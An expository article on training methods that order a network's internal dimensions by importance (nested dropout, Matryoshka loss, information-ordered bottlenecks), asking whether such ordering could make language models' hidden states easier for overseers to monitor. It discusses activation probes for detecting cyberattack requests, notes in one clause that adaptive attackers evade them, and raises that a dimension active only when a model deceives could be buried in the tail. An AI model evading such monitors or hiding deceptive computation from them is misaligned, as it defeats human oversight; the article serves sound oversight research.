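# Ordering a model's internal dimensions by importance during pretraining

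## What does it mean to order a model's internal dimensions by importance?

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, transforms them through a series of layers, and computes its output from the last list. In an ordinary network the positions in a list aren't ranked, so the fortieth number is as likely to matter as the first. Certain training methods make the first few numbers hold the information most useful for the network's task, while the later ones add detail. Researchers developed these methods mainly to make networks smaller and faster, or to search large collections of data. Whether they could also make large language models easier to oversee is a separate question, which requires some background on what the numbers are and how people read them today.

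### Hidden states and how overseers read them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. For every token, at every layer, it holds one list of numbers, the hidden state. Each position in the list is a dimension. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and in a transformer a layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as

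h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the state after the attention term has gone in. Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. The hidden state on its way through the layers has a name of its own, the residual stream, and every component reads from it and writes back to it.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 3 nats, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one in twenty. Developers then fine-tune the model with shorter training on chosen examples or rewards, which turns it into an assistant and teaches it, among other things, what to refuse.

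An overseer, whether a person or an automated system, can judge a model by its output or its hidden states. The cheapest way to check hidden states is with a probe, a small classifier that takes them as input and returns a score for some property, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The simplest kind multiplies each dimension by a learned weight, adds up the results, and averages over tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their best probes matched a prompted language model at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, because the model computes its hidden states anyway. Google has put such probes into production. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and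 adaptive attackers still get past them.

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to label. To find unexpected ones, researchers would like to read the dimensions directly, but a single dimension or neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, so each dimension carries parts of several. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to undo this. An SAE is a separate network that represents each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that a human can interpret each feature, though *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that sparsity is an imperfect proxy for interpretability. The dictionary contains many features, and a standard SAE doesn't indicate which to read first. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs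 to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) orders the SAE's features but leaves the underlying model unchanged.

### Why the dimensions carry no rank

Suppose one layer computes x = Au from its input u, and the next computes y = Bx. Swap the first two numbers in x by swapping two rows of A, then swap the matching columns of B. The output y stays exactly as it was. The same trick works for any rotation. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, one that turns or reflects a list of numbers without changing its length, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Replace A with QA and B with BQᵀ. The internal list becomes Qx, every number in it may differ from before, and yet

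y = BQᵀQAu = BAu.

A transformer's residual stream has this freedom too, provided that the same Q goes into every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. The normalization step between layers might seem to stand in the way. It usually does not, as *QuaRot* (2024) explains: the common version, RMSNorm, divides the hidden state by its overall size, which a rotation leaves alone, and any separate scaling of single dimensions can move into the neighbouring weights first. (The numbers inside an MLP have less freedom. A nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, so reordering them is harmless but rotating them is not.)

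Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, using a transformer with 200 million parameters and a form of normalization that rotation doesn't affect. They multiplied a random rotation into its weights, which changed the loss of about 3.02 nats by less than it varies between two training runs with different random seeds. They also trained models with fixed random rotations around every layer, and those learned as well as the ordinary one.

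So the label "dimension 7" normally means nothing. Under this symmetry, a feature points in an arbitrary direction, and each of the d dimensions holds roughly 1/√d of its size. For the 1,280 dimensions of that model, that is under 3 percent. An overseer who read only the first fifty dimensions would see a small part of every feature.

### Outlier channels

Trained transformers do not quite behave this way. In a typical layer of their model, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. Tim Dettmers had earlier reported values up to twenty times larger than those in any other dimension. The usual measure of the effect is kurtosis, which is 3 for numbers that follow a bell curve and rises when a few are extreme. The hidden states in Elhage and colleagues' model had a kurtosis far above 3. After a random rotation it was almost exactly 3, so the large values were aligned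 with individual dimensions.

Something in training must therefore treat the dimensions as special. Elhage and colleagues ruled out normalization and found strong evidence against rounding error, which left them suspecting the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, for years the standard optimizer, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. If the gradient is (3, 1), plain gradient descent steps along (3, 1), but Adam's first step is equally large in both coordinates, so it goes along (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam steps straight along the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even though rotating them leaves the loss unchanged. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces this to the squaring of each gradient entry,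 which does not commute with rotation. Reordering dimensions or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, so it can favour individual dimensions but gives no reason for dimension 1 to come before dimension 900.

Direct tests support the suspicion. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained small GPT-2 models and measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp, and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. The model trained with gradient descent also predicted worst, so poor training could explain its low kurtosis. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, controlled for this by training the same 12-million-parameter model to the same loss with each method, which took gradient descent about sixteen times as many steps. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near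 zero without it. Muon, whose updates do not depend on the choice of axes, gave the mildest outliers of any optimizer that *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared. A larger Muon-trained model also had few outliers, but *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) cautions that the model's developers had changed the architecture as well.

The optimizer may explain why a large value sits on one dimension, but not what the value does. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS each have outlier dimensions that stay the same whatever the text, and argues that these dimensions serve to rescale the others. RMSNorm divides the whole hidden state by its root mean square, so a large outlier shrinks every other entry. For a state of (100, 1, 1, 1), the root mean square is about 50, so the three ordinary entries become 0.02 instead of the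 1 they would be if the first entry were also 1. RMSNorm then multiplies the outlier by a tiny learned weight (0.006 in one case, compared with a typical 1), so little of it reaches the next layer. Even so, capping values at 100 made the training of a 2-billion-parameter model collapse, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss from 1.964 to 1.970. Models with an explicit gate for rescaling had smaller outliers and slightly lower loss.

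Outlier channels do not provide the ordering an overseer would want. They single out a few dimensions and leave the rest unranked, and those few seem to carry almost no information about the text.

### Principal components, and what "importance" means

The familiar example of an ordered representation is principal component analysis (PCA). If each hidden state is a point in a space with d axes, PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on for all d directions. These directions are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, sorted from largest eigenvalue to smallest, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its direction. If points in a plane have variance 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first coordinate alone keeps 90 percent of the variance. PCA is relevant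 here because, for every k, the first k principal coordinates allow a better linear reconstruction of the data, in squared error, than any other k coordinates.

PCA has been used to look inside networks since at least 1991, when, as Barez and colleagues recount, Jeffrey Elman applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to follow them as the network processed a sentence word by word. PCA is also directly linked to ordered training. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) studied autoencoders, networks that squeeze data into a code in a narrow layer and then rebuild the data from it. An ordinary linear autoencoder finds the same space as PCA but in arbitrary coordinates because, as explained above, the decoder can undo any invertible change to the code. With nested dropout, which cuts the code off at a random point during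 training, and one further constraint, they recovered PCA's own axes in PCA's order.

Spread is not the same thing as importance, though. A hidden state can vary widely along a direction that later layers ignore. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, estimate the damage from deleting a direction u as a product,

(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu),

in which C records how strongly the hidden states extend along u, and H how sharply the model's output reacts to a small push that way. They removed 30 percent of the residual stream's dimensions from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Choosing what to cut by a form of PCA raised the loss by about 1.6 nats. Choosing with the help of H raised it by about 0.9, which is still severe.

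Here, a dimension's importance means how much the training loss rises when that dimension is removed. The prefix of a hidden state is its first k dimensions, and the tail is the rest. A representation is well ordered when the loss computed from the prefix alone falls steeply as k grows from 1, then flattens. Prefixes are more useful to consider than single dimensions because the importance of individual dimensions does not simply add up. If two dimensions carry the same information, removing either one alone does not raise the loss, but removing both may raise it a great deal.

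The definition can also give a high rank to dimensions that would be close to useless to an overseer who wants to know what the model is representing. For example, *BERT Busters* (2021) reported that disabling a few outlier dimensions, less than 0.0001 percent of a model's parameters, badly disrupted the model.

### The proposal

Suppose a developer pretrained a language model so that its hidden states were ordered in this sense. An overseer with limited time could study the dimensions in order, starting with the first, knowing that any left unread contributed less to the model's predictions. This would probably save mainly scarce expert effort, which goes into interpreting features, testing directions and following up surprises. The saving in computing time would matter less, because a probe over the full hidden state already takes very little compute.

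No one appears to have published a test of importance ordering for this purpose. Rippel and colleagues wanted fast retrieval and adjustable compression. Two forum posts have more similar aims. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes training a model so that chosen concepts end up in known places, without ranking anything. *Monitorability as a training objective* reports an experiment with small transformers navigating a grid. A linear probe could identify their position about 95 percent of the time when they were trained to predict several steps ahead, against 71 percent with ordinary training. One of the objectives also produced a much more compressed representation, which the post's author expected to make monitoring more robust or require less compute. It did neither, and the objective that spread information most widely gave the lowest-dimensional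 monitor. This toy experiment didn't involve ordering, but it is a reason not to assume that a compact representation is easy to monitor.

The proposal rests on three claims, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

1. *A developer can impose the order cheaply.* The comparison that counts is between the ordered model at full width and an ordinary model trained with the same resources. Developers look at this closely: Qiu and colleagues report differences of a few thousandths in the final loss.

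2. *The first dimensions hold what an overseer needs.* The training loss averages over all text, most of which has nothing to do with safety. A dimension that matters only when the model is deceiving someone could be vital to an overseer and still sit deep in the tail.

3. *The order lasts.* Developers fine-tune a model after pretraining, often repeatedly, and usually with objectives that make no mention of order. Since the ordinary loss is the same for a hidden state and for any rotation of it, that loss alone gives training no reason to keep the first dimensions first.

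## How do training objectives put dimensions in order?

Ordered training computes the loss with the end of an internal vector cut off, which breaks the rotational symmetry of the ordinary loss. Because the network often has to work from the first few dimensions alone, it does best if those dimensions carry the most useful information. Nested dropout cuts the vector at a random point on each training step. The later Matryoshka loss, now widely used in search systems, cuts it at a few fixed points and adds up the losses.

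### Nested dropout

Ordinary dropout, a method from Geoffrey Hinton's group, zeroes units at random during training, each independently of the rest. Rippel and colleagues made the choice depend on position instead. In their autoencoders, the encoder passes the decoder a code of K numbers, the latents. A training step runs as follows:

1. Encode each example in the batch.
2. For each example, draw a random cut-off k between 1 and K.
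3. Keep the first k latents and set the others to zero.
4. Decode the shortened code and measure the squared distance between the result and the original input.
5. Adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce that error.

Over many steps, this procedure minimizes the expected loss

L = p(1)L₁ + p(2)L₂ + … + p(K)L_K,

where p(k) is the probability of drawing cut-off k, and L_k is the average error when the decoder has only the first k latents. To see where the order comes from, write G_j for the amount by which the error falls when latent j joins the ones before it, and L₀ for the error with no latents at all. Then

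L = L₀ − Σ_j P(k ≥ j) G_j.

The weight on latent j's gain is the probability that latent j is kept. That probability can only fall as j rises, so the same gain lowers the loss more if it comes earlier in the code. If some cut-off never occurs, the latents on either side of it have equal weights and become interchangeable. A strict order therefore requires every cut-off to have a nonzero probability.

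Rippel and colleagues drew k, the number of latents to keep, from a geometric distribution, p(k) = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), so latent j is kept with probability ρ^(j−1). Late latents train very slowly because a latent gets no gradient from an example in which it was cut. With 100 latents and ρ = 0.9, only about one draw in 200 keeps more than 50 latents, and about three in 100,000 keep all 100.

Their remedy, unit sweeping, relies on the fact that an early latent is mostly present without the late ones, so it converges to values that hardly depend on them. Once the first latent has converged, they freeze it by dropping its gradients from the optimization, then do the same with the second, and so on. A uniform weight penalty would also overwhelm the small gradients of the late latents, so they scale the penalty separately for each latent.

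### Why truncation recovers principal components

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Suppose the data are points in a plane, centred on zero, with variance 4 along the horizontal axis, variance 1 along the vertical axis, and no correlation between the two. An autoencoder encodes each point by its position along two perpendicular unit vectors, the first at an angle θ to the horizontal.

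With both latents, the decoder recovers every point exactly. The error is 0 at every θ, so ordinary training gives no reason to prefer one angle to another. With only the first latent, the decoder loses whatever variance lies along the second direction, which is

4 sin²θ + cos²θ = 1 + 3 sin²θ.

This error is 1 at θ = 0, 2.5 at 45 degrees, and 4 at 90 degrees, where the two latents have swapped. If training drops the second latent with probability p, the expected error is p(1 + 3 sin²θ), which is lowest at θ = 0 for any p above zero, so truncation selects both the axes and their order. Rotating the first direction by 180 degrees only flips its sign and gives the same error.

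Rippel and colleagues proved the general result for what they call a semi-linear autoencoder. Its decoder is linear, and its encoder is either linear or linear followed by a sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The code must be no longer than the data, the error must be squared distance, every cut-off must have positive probability, and the decoder's columns must be orthonormal. Under these conditions, the best solution is exactly PCA, with the direction of greatest variance first. Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, state one further assumption, that no two of the leading variances are equal. If both axes in the example had variance 4, the truncated error would be 4 at every angle, so no direction would be favored.

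The proof uses the property of PCA noted earlier, that its first k coordinates give the best linear reconstruction for every k at once. A single solution can therefore minimize every term in the expected loss, so any solution that minimizes the weighted sum must also minimize each term separately. The first latent alone must give the best one-dimensional reconstruction, and the first two together must give the best two-dimensional one, so the second latent has to supply the second principal component. The same argument applies to each later latent. The reconstruction doesn't determine the latents' scale, since one could double a latent and halve its column in the decoder, but the orthonormality condition does.

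The theorem has two consequences for ordered training in general. First, every optimum of nested dropout is also an optimum of the ordinary autoencoder, so in this setting ordering the dimensions does not worsen reconstruction at full width. Second, the distribution over cut-offs does not affect the optimal solution, provided that every cut-off has nonzero probability. In the linear case, the data alone determine how quickly information decays along the code, although Rippel and colleagues describe the distribution as a way to set that rate.

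The distribution does affect how long training takes. In the two-axis example, the curvature of the expected error at its minimum is 6p, so a rare cut-off gives only a weak gradient towards the right angle. Similar variances also weaken the gradient. If they are 4 and 3.9 instead of 4 and 1, the curvature falls to 0.2p. Bao and colleagues found that in linear autoencoders, gradient descent quickly finds the right subspace, then moves slowly along a narrow, nearly circular valley in the loss towards the right axes within it. The difficulty grows with the number of latents. Because the loss barely changes during this stage, a developer could conclude that training had finished while the order was still far from complete. They added a term to the update that rotates the latents directly, which recovered the principal components much faster.

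### Sampling one prefix or summing over all of them

Sampling a random cut-off gives, on average, the same gradient as the full sum over cut-offs, so either method can be used to minimize the expected loss. Sampling needs only one decoding per example, but Bao and colleagues point out that the noise it adds keeps nested dropout from converging to the exact PCA solution. They therefore replaced the random draw with its exact expectation, which requires K decodings per example for a network with K latents.

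Linear models avoid most of that extra computation. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (Talukder, Chlenski and Pe'er, 2026) shows that the errors for all d prefixes depend on the same few d × d matrices. Computing those matrices once adds on the order of d² operations to the much larger matrix products that training needs anyway. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses a similar shortcut to sum over every prefix in autoencoders whose latents are products of linear terms.

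With a nonlinear encoder, the overhead is a factor that grows with d, according to Talukder and colleagues. In a language model, it would depend heavily on which layer is truncated. Truncating the final hidden state means repeating only the output layer for each prefix, while truncating a layer halfway through the network means repeating every later layer as well. With thousands of dimensions, summing over every prefix of a middle layer is infeasible. The alternatives are to sample prefixes, which may reduce the model's capability, or to sum over a short list of them.

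### The Matryoshka loss

Kusupati, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Matryoshka Representation Learning*, chose the short list. The method takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. If F(x) is the vector that a network produces for input x, and y is the correct label, the loss for one example is

Σ_{m ∈ M} c_m · ℓ(W⁽ᵐ⁾F(x)₁:ₘ, y).

Here M is the set of prefix lengths, F(x)₁:ₘ is the first m dimensions, W⁽ᵐ⁾ is a linear classifier for that length, ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, and c_m is a weight, which Kusupati and colleagues set to 1. Each length can have its own classifier, or all of them can share one, with the prefix of length m using only its first m columns. The shared version saves memory and suits the many language models that use one matrix for both input embeddings and output predictions. They used it for BERT, an early transformer.

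Their main test used ResNet-50, an image network with a final vector of 2,048 dimensions, on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained with nine prefix lengths, doubling from 8 to 2,048. For comparison, they also trained a separate network for each length, with a final vector of that length. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly at each length, for the prefixes and for the separate networks.

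| Dimensions used | Separate network of that width | Matryoshka, one classifier per length | Matryoshka, shared classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 56.7 |
| 16 | 72.9 | 73.5 | 71.9 |
| 64 | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| 256 | 75.7 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| 2,048 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 |

One network thus did about as well at every width as nine networks each trained for a single width. Ordinary training doesn't produce this result. When Kusupati and colleagues fitted a classifier to eight dimensions chosen at random from the ordinary 2,048-dimensional vector, it got 4.6 percent right. They lacked the resources to repeat runs and reported no error bars, so the differences of a few tenths in the table may be noise. The shared classifier's ten-point deficit at eight dimensions is surely too large to be noise, and it matters more for language models with shared matrices.

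To find images similar to a query, a system could compare just the first 16 dimensions across the whole database, shortlist 200 candidates, and rank those with all 2,048. This matched the accuracy of a full comparison and ran about 14 times faster. The paper's appendix reports a less favourable result for ALIGN, a model that matches images with text. Without training on the labels, the Matryoshka version classified 62.3 percent of ImageNet images correctly at full width, against 66.4 percent for the baseline.

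The method orders only the vector the loss is applied to, which in these experiments was the network's final output. The formula doesn't constrain the order of dimensions in the hidden states of earlier layers. An overseer who wanted to read a middle layer's dimensions in order of importance would need the truncation to happen there too.

### Order between blocks, but not within them

Using nine prefix lengths instead of all 2,048 keeps the computation manageable but loses most of the ranking. The lengths divide the vector into nine blocks, dimensions 1 to 8, 9 to 16, 17 to 32, and so on up to 1,025 to 2,048. Each prefix in the loss includes either all of a block or none of it. Rotating the dimensions within a block, and rotating the matching columns of the classifiers to compensate, therefore leaves all nine losses unchanged. As a result, the loss doesn't rank dimension 1 above dimension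 8, and it puts no order on the 1,024 dimensions in the final block, which make up half the vector.

Kusupati and colleagues found that accuracy rose smoothly at widths between the trained ones. This isn't evidence that dimensions are ordered within a block, because a larger share of the block would carry more information than a smaller share even if the information were spread arbitrarily over it.

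The choice of lengths also affects which dimensions hold the information. When Kusupati and colleagues replaced the doubling lengths with evenly spaced ones (8, 212, 416 and so on), accuracy at 16 dimensions fell from 67.9 to 61.1 percent, while accuracy at full width rose slightly, from 71.0 to 71.4 percent. They measured accuracy by giving each image the label of its nearest neighbour. An overseer who planned to study the first fifty dimensions one at a time would want many of the lengths to fall in that range.

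Talukder and colleagues call the version with every prefix "full-prefix" and the usual one "sparse". For a linear autoencoder, the full-prefix loss has the same optimum as nested dropout, which is the principal directions in order, with only their signs left free. In tests of this on synthetic data and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the full-prefix directions lined up almost perfectly with those of PCA, except late in the order, where neighbouring variances are nearly equal. The sparse directions did not line up consistently.

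Talukder and colleagues also tried a different objective, Fisher's criterion, which measures how far apart labelled classes lie relative to the spread within each class. Training on it with every prefix should order the directions by how well they separate the classes. This worked almost perfectly on synthetic data. On Fashion-MNIST, alignment got worse for every method, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimization. A direction with little variance can come first if the objective depends on it. In a language model trained this way, the order would reflect the model's objective, next-token prediction.

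Another way to impose an order is to penalize later dimensions more heavily. Bao and colleagues proved that one such scheme also recovers PCA. But a penalty on size has no direct link to the task. Talukder and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on images of handwritten digits, once with the full-prefix loss and once with a penalty on the size of each dimension that increased along the code. In both cases, the dimensions' average size fell steadily from first to last. They also tested how well a probe could recognize the digit from each dimension alone. The rank correlation between a dimension's average size and its probe's accuracy was 0.96 with the full-prefix loss and 0.85 with the penalty. The first three dimensions were enough to come close to full accuracy with the full-prefix loss, while the penalized network needed about six.

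### Beyond linear models

The PCA theorem works because the best two-dimensional linear code contains the best one-dimensional code, so any positive weights on the losses lead to the same solution. In a nonlinear network, the best way to describe a photograph in eight numbers may not be the first half of the best way to describe it in sixteen. Where the two conflict, training reaches a compromise that depends on how the losses are weighted. Kusupati and colleagues' results show some sign of this. Doubling the weight on the eight-dimensional loss raised accuracy at eight dimensions from 66.6 to 69.5 percent and barely changed it at full width. Adding a four-dimensional prefix gave only 27 percent accuracy at four dimensions and lowered full-width accuracy from 76.8 to 76.4 percent.

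Truncation still produces useful orders in deep networks, even without a theorem. Rippel and colleagues trained deep autoencoders with tens of millions of parameters on about 79 million small images, using binary codes. They could then search a database as a tree, using each bit of a code in turn to pick a branch. With a million entries and 2,048-bit codes, a search took about 200 microseconds, about 15,000 times faster than comparing the query with every entry. Later researchers have applied the same idea under other names, such as information-ordered bottlenecks. *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning* (2025) seeks an order among eigenfunctions, the function-space counterparts of the eigenvectors in PCA. Truncation also extends to codes longer than the data, which the theorem does not cover. For their ordered SAE, Wang and colleagues combined it with a mask that keeps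 only a fixed number of latents active.

Bekasov and Murray (2020), in *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows*, provide a small but informative test of what happens when an order has to coexist with another objective. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns each data point into an equal number of latents, and training makes the observed data as probable as possible under the model. The latents usually follow a round bell-shaped distribution, which looks the same from every direction, so the probability gives no reason to favour one set of axes. Bekasov and Murray added the nested dropout error to the usual loss:

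−log p(x) + λ · E_k[squared error when the flow rebuilds x from its first k latents].

On three-dimensional synthetic data with variances 1, 0.1 and 0.01, a linear flow trained this way matched PCA. Its reconstruction error from one latent was 0.037, compared with 0.321 for the ordinary flow, and it fit the data equally well. A second linear flow, built from different matrices, gave less consistent results. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordered flow reconstructed images from few latents far better than the ordinary one, but its log-likelihood was about 4 percent worse. Other settings narrowed that gap, though all but one of the results still fell slightly short of the ordinary flow. Ordering the latents did not worsen the fit where the architecture could rotate them freely, but it generally did in a more complicated network.

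A training objective can order dimensions perfectly without making the order useful. The case for reading only the first dimensions depends on a steep spectrum, meaning that importance falls rapidly from the first dimensions to the last. The objective does not guarantee this, because the steepness depends on the data and the task. Suppose the two axes in the earlier example had variances of 2.6 and 2.4. Nested dropout would still put the larger one first, but the first latent would account for only 52 percent of the variance instead of 80.

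### Does the Matryoshka loss ensure an order?

Several papers in 2026 argued that the Matryoshka loss does too little to control the order of dimensions. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMRL*, object that it trains each prefix to be usable but doesn't explicitly require the most informative features to come first. They work on text embeddings, in which a language model turns each passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar vectors.

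To fix this, they learn a better set of axes before truncating the embeddings. They train an extra matrix W alongside the model, compute the eigenvectors of WWᵀ, sort them by eigenvalue, and express each embedding in those directions. They then apply the Matryoshka loss to prefixes of the rotated vector. The rotation doesn't change the similarity of two complete embeddings, so it can help only by improving the prefixes. They update the eigenvectors approximately, which keeps the slowdown in training below 1 percent.

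Chen and colleagues evaluated the method on MTEB, a benchmark of 56 English datasets for search, classification and related tasks. They also tried a version that learns a rotation but doesn't sort its directions. These are the average scores with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model:

| Dimensions used | Matryoshka loss | Learned rotation, unsorted | Learned rotation, sorted (SpecMRL) |
|---|---|---|---|
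| 1,024 | 60.97 | 60.59 | 60.94 |
| 512 | 60.54 | 60.91 | 61.61 |
| 128 | 57.88 | 59.28 | 60.46 |
| 64 | 54.73 | 57.19 | 58.53 |

The gain was largest for short prefixes, and the same pattern appeared in three other models. With Qwen3-4B, for instance, the score at 128 of 2,560 dimensions rose from 60.20 to 63.51. Sorting explains only part of the gain, since nearly two-thirds of the 3.8-point improvement at 64 dimensions came from the unsorted rotation. The baseline was also weaker than necessary, because the standard settings gave the 64-dimensional loss a tenth of the weight of the full-width loss. With equal weights, the plain Matryoshka loss scored 56.48 at 64 dimensions and SpecMRL 59.30.

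As Chen and colleagues say, the loss doesn't explicitly constrain the order. But it does favour informative prefixes, and their results suggest that part of the difficulty is finding them. They added an ordinary linear layer to the model, which could have represented exactly the same rotation, and trained it with the same loss, but it reached only 57.03 at 64 dimensions. Bao and colleagues found a similar gap in linear autoencoders, where the objective had the right optimum but gradient descent was very slow to reach it.

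Matryoshka training orders dimensions only loosely by variance. Chen and colleagues compared the first 128 dimensions of Matryoshka embeddings with the top 128 principal directions of the same embeddings. The overlap was 28 percent, against 12 percent for a random choice, and SpecMRL raised it to 43 percent. A Matryoshka prefix therefore may not resemble the leading components of PCA, though this is not a fault in itself, since variance is not the same as importance.

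Chen and colleagues divided SpecMRL's sorted directions into 20 equal bands and measured how much of the embeddings' squared length fell into each. The last band, supposedly the least important, held 21.7 percent. Deleting it raised the average score from 60.94 to 61.35. They don't know what causes this anomaly. Sorting by a learned eigenvalue is evidently not the same as sorting by usefulness, and an overseer could not ignore a tail like this one on the grounds that it is small.

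Other proposed corrections keep the axes unchanged and add terms to the loss. *MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trains each prefix to reproduce the relations among tokens found in the full vector, and also passes information from later layers back to earlier ones. Chen and colleagues, who developed a rival method, tested only the prefix training on Qwen3-0.6B. It scored 0.36 points higher than the plain Matryoshka loss at 64 dimensions and slightly lower at every larger width.

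Nothing in the Matryoshka loss stops the tail from repeating what the prefix already holds, so *MIC* (Dang, Nguyen and Pham, 2026) penalizes strong correlations between the two. With BERT, the method raised accuracy at 16 dimensions from 46.4 to 59.5 percent on Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank. But at 32 dimensions on TweetEval, a collection of tweets, the score fell from 60.5 to 57.5. A second penalty pushes the dimensions within each prefix towards equal variance. This suits compression, where a system uses the whole prefix at once and every dimension should be useful. But it hinders an overseer reading the prefix one dimension at a time, because it evens out the differences in variance that could show which dimension to read first.

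## What do the first dimensions of an ordered representation contain?

Truncation puts the dimensions that most reduce the loss first, but it doesn't specify what they represent. Researchers have investigated this by decoding prefixes, fitting probes to them and comparing them with human labels. Broad distinctions usually come before fine ones, but which distinctions count as broad depends on the loss, and in several of these systems other design choices also encouraged a broad-to-fine order.

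### Information-ordered bottlenecks

In *Information-Ordered Bottlenecks for Adaptive Semantic Compression*, Ho, Zhao and Wandelt (2023) built autoencoders whose narrow layer, the bottleneck, works at any width. They minimized a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors at all widths. Their "geometric" version is nested dropout with unit sweeping. Their "linear" version gives every width the same weight and computes the whole sum at each training step.

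They tested both on images whose structure they knew in advance. Each image was 32 × 32 pixels and showed one or more disks on an empty background. A disk takes three numbers to describe, two for position and one for radius, so an image with two disks has 1,024 pixels but only six degrees of freedom. When they decoded prefixes from the linear version, one disk was complete at about three latents and the other at about six. PCA reconstructions of the same images changed gradually from a blurred average towards the right picture.

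This is Ho and colleagues' clearest evidence that the order is "semantically meaningful", but it concerns groups of latents. The objective doesn't require the three numbers that describe a disk to occupy separate latents, and they didn't show that each number has its own. When they moved in a straight line between the codes of two images, the disks changed in size or location, and they concluded only that the latents may encode those properties. The first latent alone might contain a mixture of position and radius.

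Ho and colleagues also tried photographs, using CLIP, a model that matches images with text and represents each picture as a vector of 768 numbers. They compressed the vectors for about 100,000 photographs through a bottleneck of up to 384 latents and fed the results to an image generator. The kind of object and the camera conditions appeared first, followed by backgrounds, clothing and secondary objects. They judged this by looking at example pictures. Much of this ordering comes from CLIP, which already places images with similar meanings close together. An autoencoder that minimizes squared distance between CLIP vectors will keep the differences in meaning that CLIP makes largest.

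The training procedure also affected the first latents. In the geometric version, they drifted while training continued on later ones. That version compressed the photographs well at widths of 200 or more but badly at widths below ten, so it is poorly suited to reading a short prefix.

### How many dimensions matter

An ordered code offers a way to estimate intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of values that can describe the data. Ho and colleagues opened the bottleneck one latent at a time and computed

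D = 2(ℓ_(k+1) − ℓ_k),

where ℓ_k is the log-likelihood of unseen data with k latents open, which rises as the squared error falls. They stopped when a standard statistical test no longer found the gain significant at the 5 percent level. The table compares their estimates with those from PCA and from TwoNN, a method based on distances between neighbouring points. The S-curve is a curved sheet of points in three-dimensional space.

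| Data | True dimension | Linear bottleneck | Geometric bottleneck | PCA | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.9 |
| One disk | 3 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 5.3 |
| Two disks | 6 | 7 | 7 | 37 | 13.6 |
| Three disks | 9 | 10 | 10 | 39 | 16.3 |
| Four disks | 12 | 14 | 12 | 38 | 21.4 |
| CLIP vectors of photographs | unknown | 322 | 196 | 106 | 21.4 |

The bottlenecks' estimates were within two of the true number of dimensions on all the synthetic data, while PCA needed over thirty directions for a single disk. On the photographs, the four estimates range from 21 to 322, and nobody knows which is closest. Ho and colleagues caution that their estimates depend heavily on the architecture and training. If the linear version is right, 322 of its 384 latents carry a detectable amount of information, though a detectable amount can still be tiny.

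The number of latents needed also varies by input. In a model trained on a mixture of images with one to four disks, short prefixes rebuilt the single-disk images well and the three- and four-disk images much worse, with some exceptions because overlapping disks can look like one. A prefix that is adequate on average may therefore leave out much of what matters in a complicated input.

The abstract of the journal version, *Ordered embeddings and intrinsic dimensionalities with information-ordered bottlenecks* (Ho, Zhao and Wandelt, 2025), describes the compression as "efficient", while the earlier abstract described it as "near-optimal". Both abstracts claim that the order is semantically meaningful.

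### Image tokenizers and the problem of mixed content

Some image generators predict a picture piece by piece, as language models do with text. They need a tokenizer, a network that turns the picture into a sequence of tokens and back. Each image token is a short vector, so ordering the tokens ranks whole vectors but not the numbers within them.

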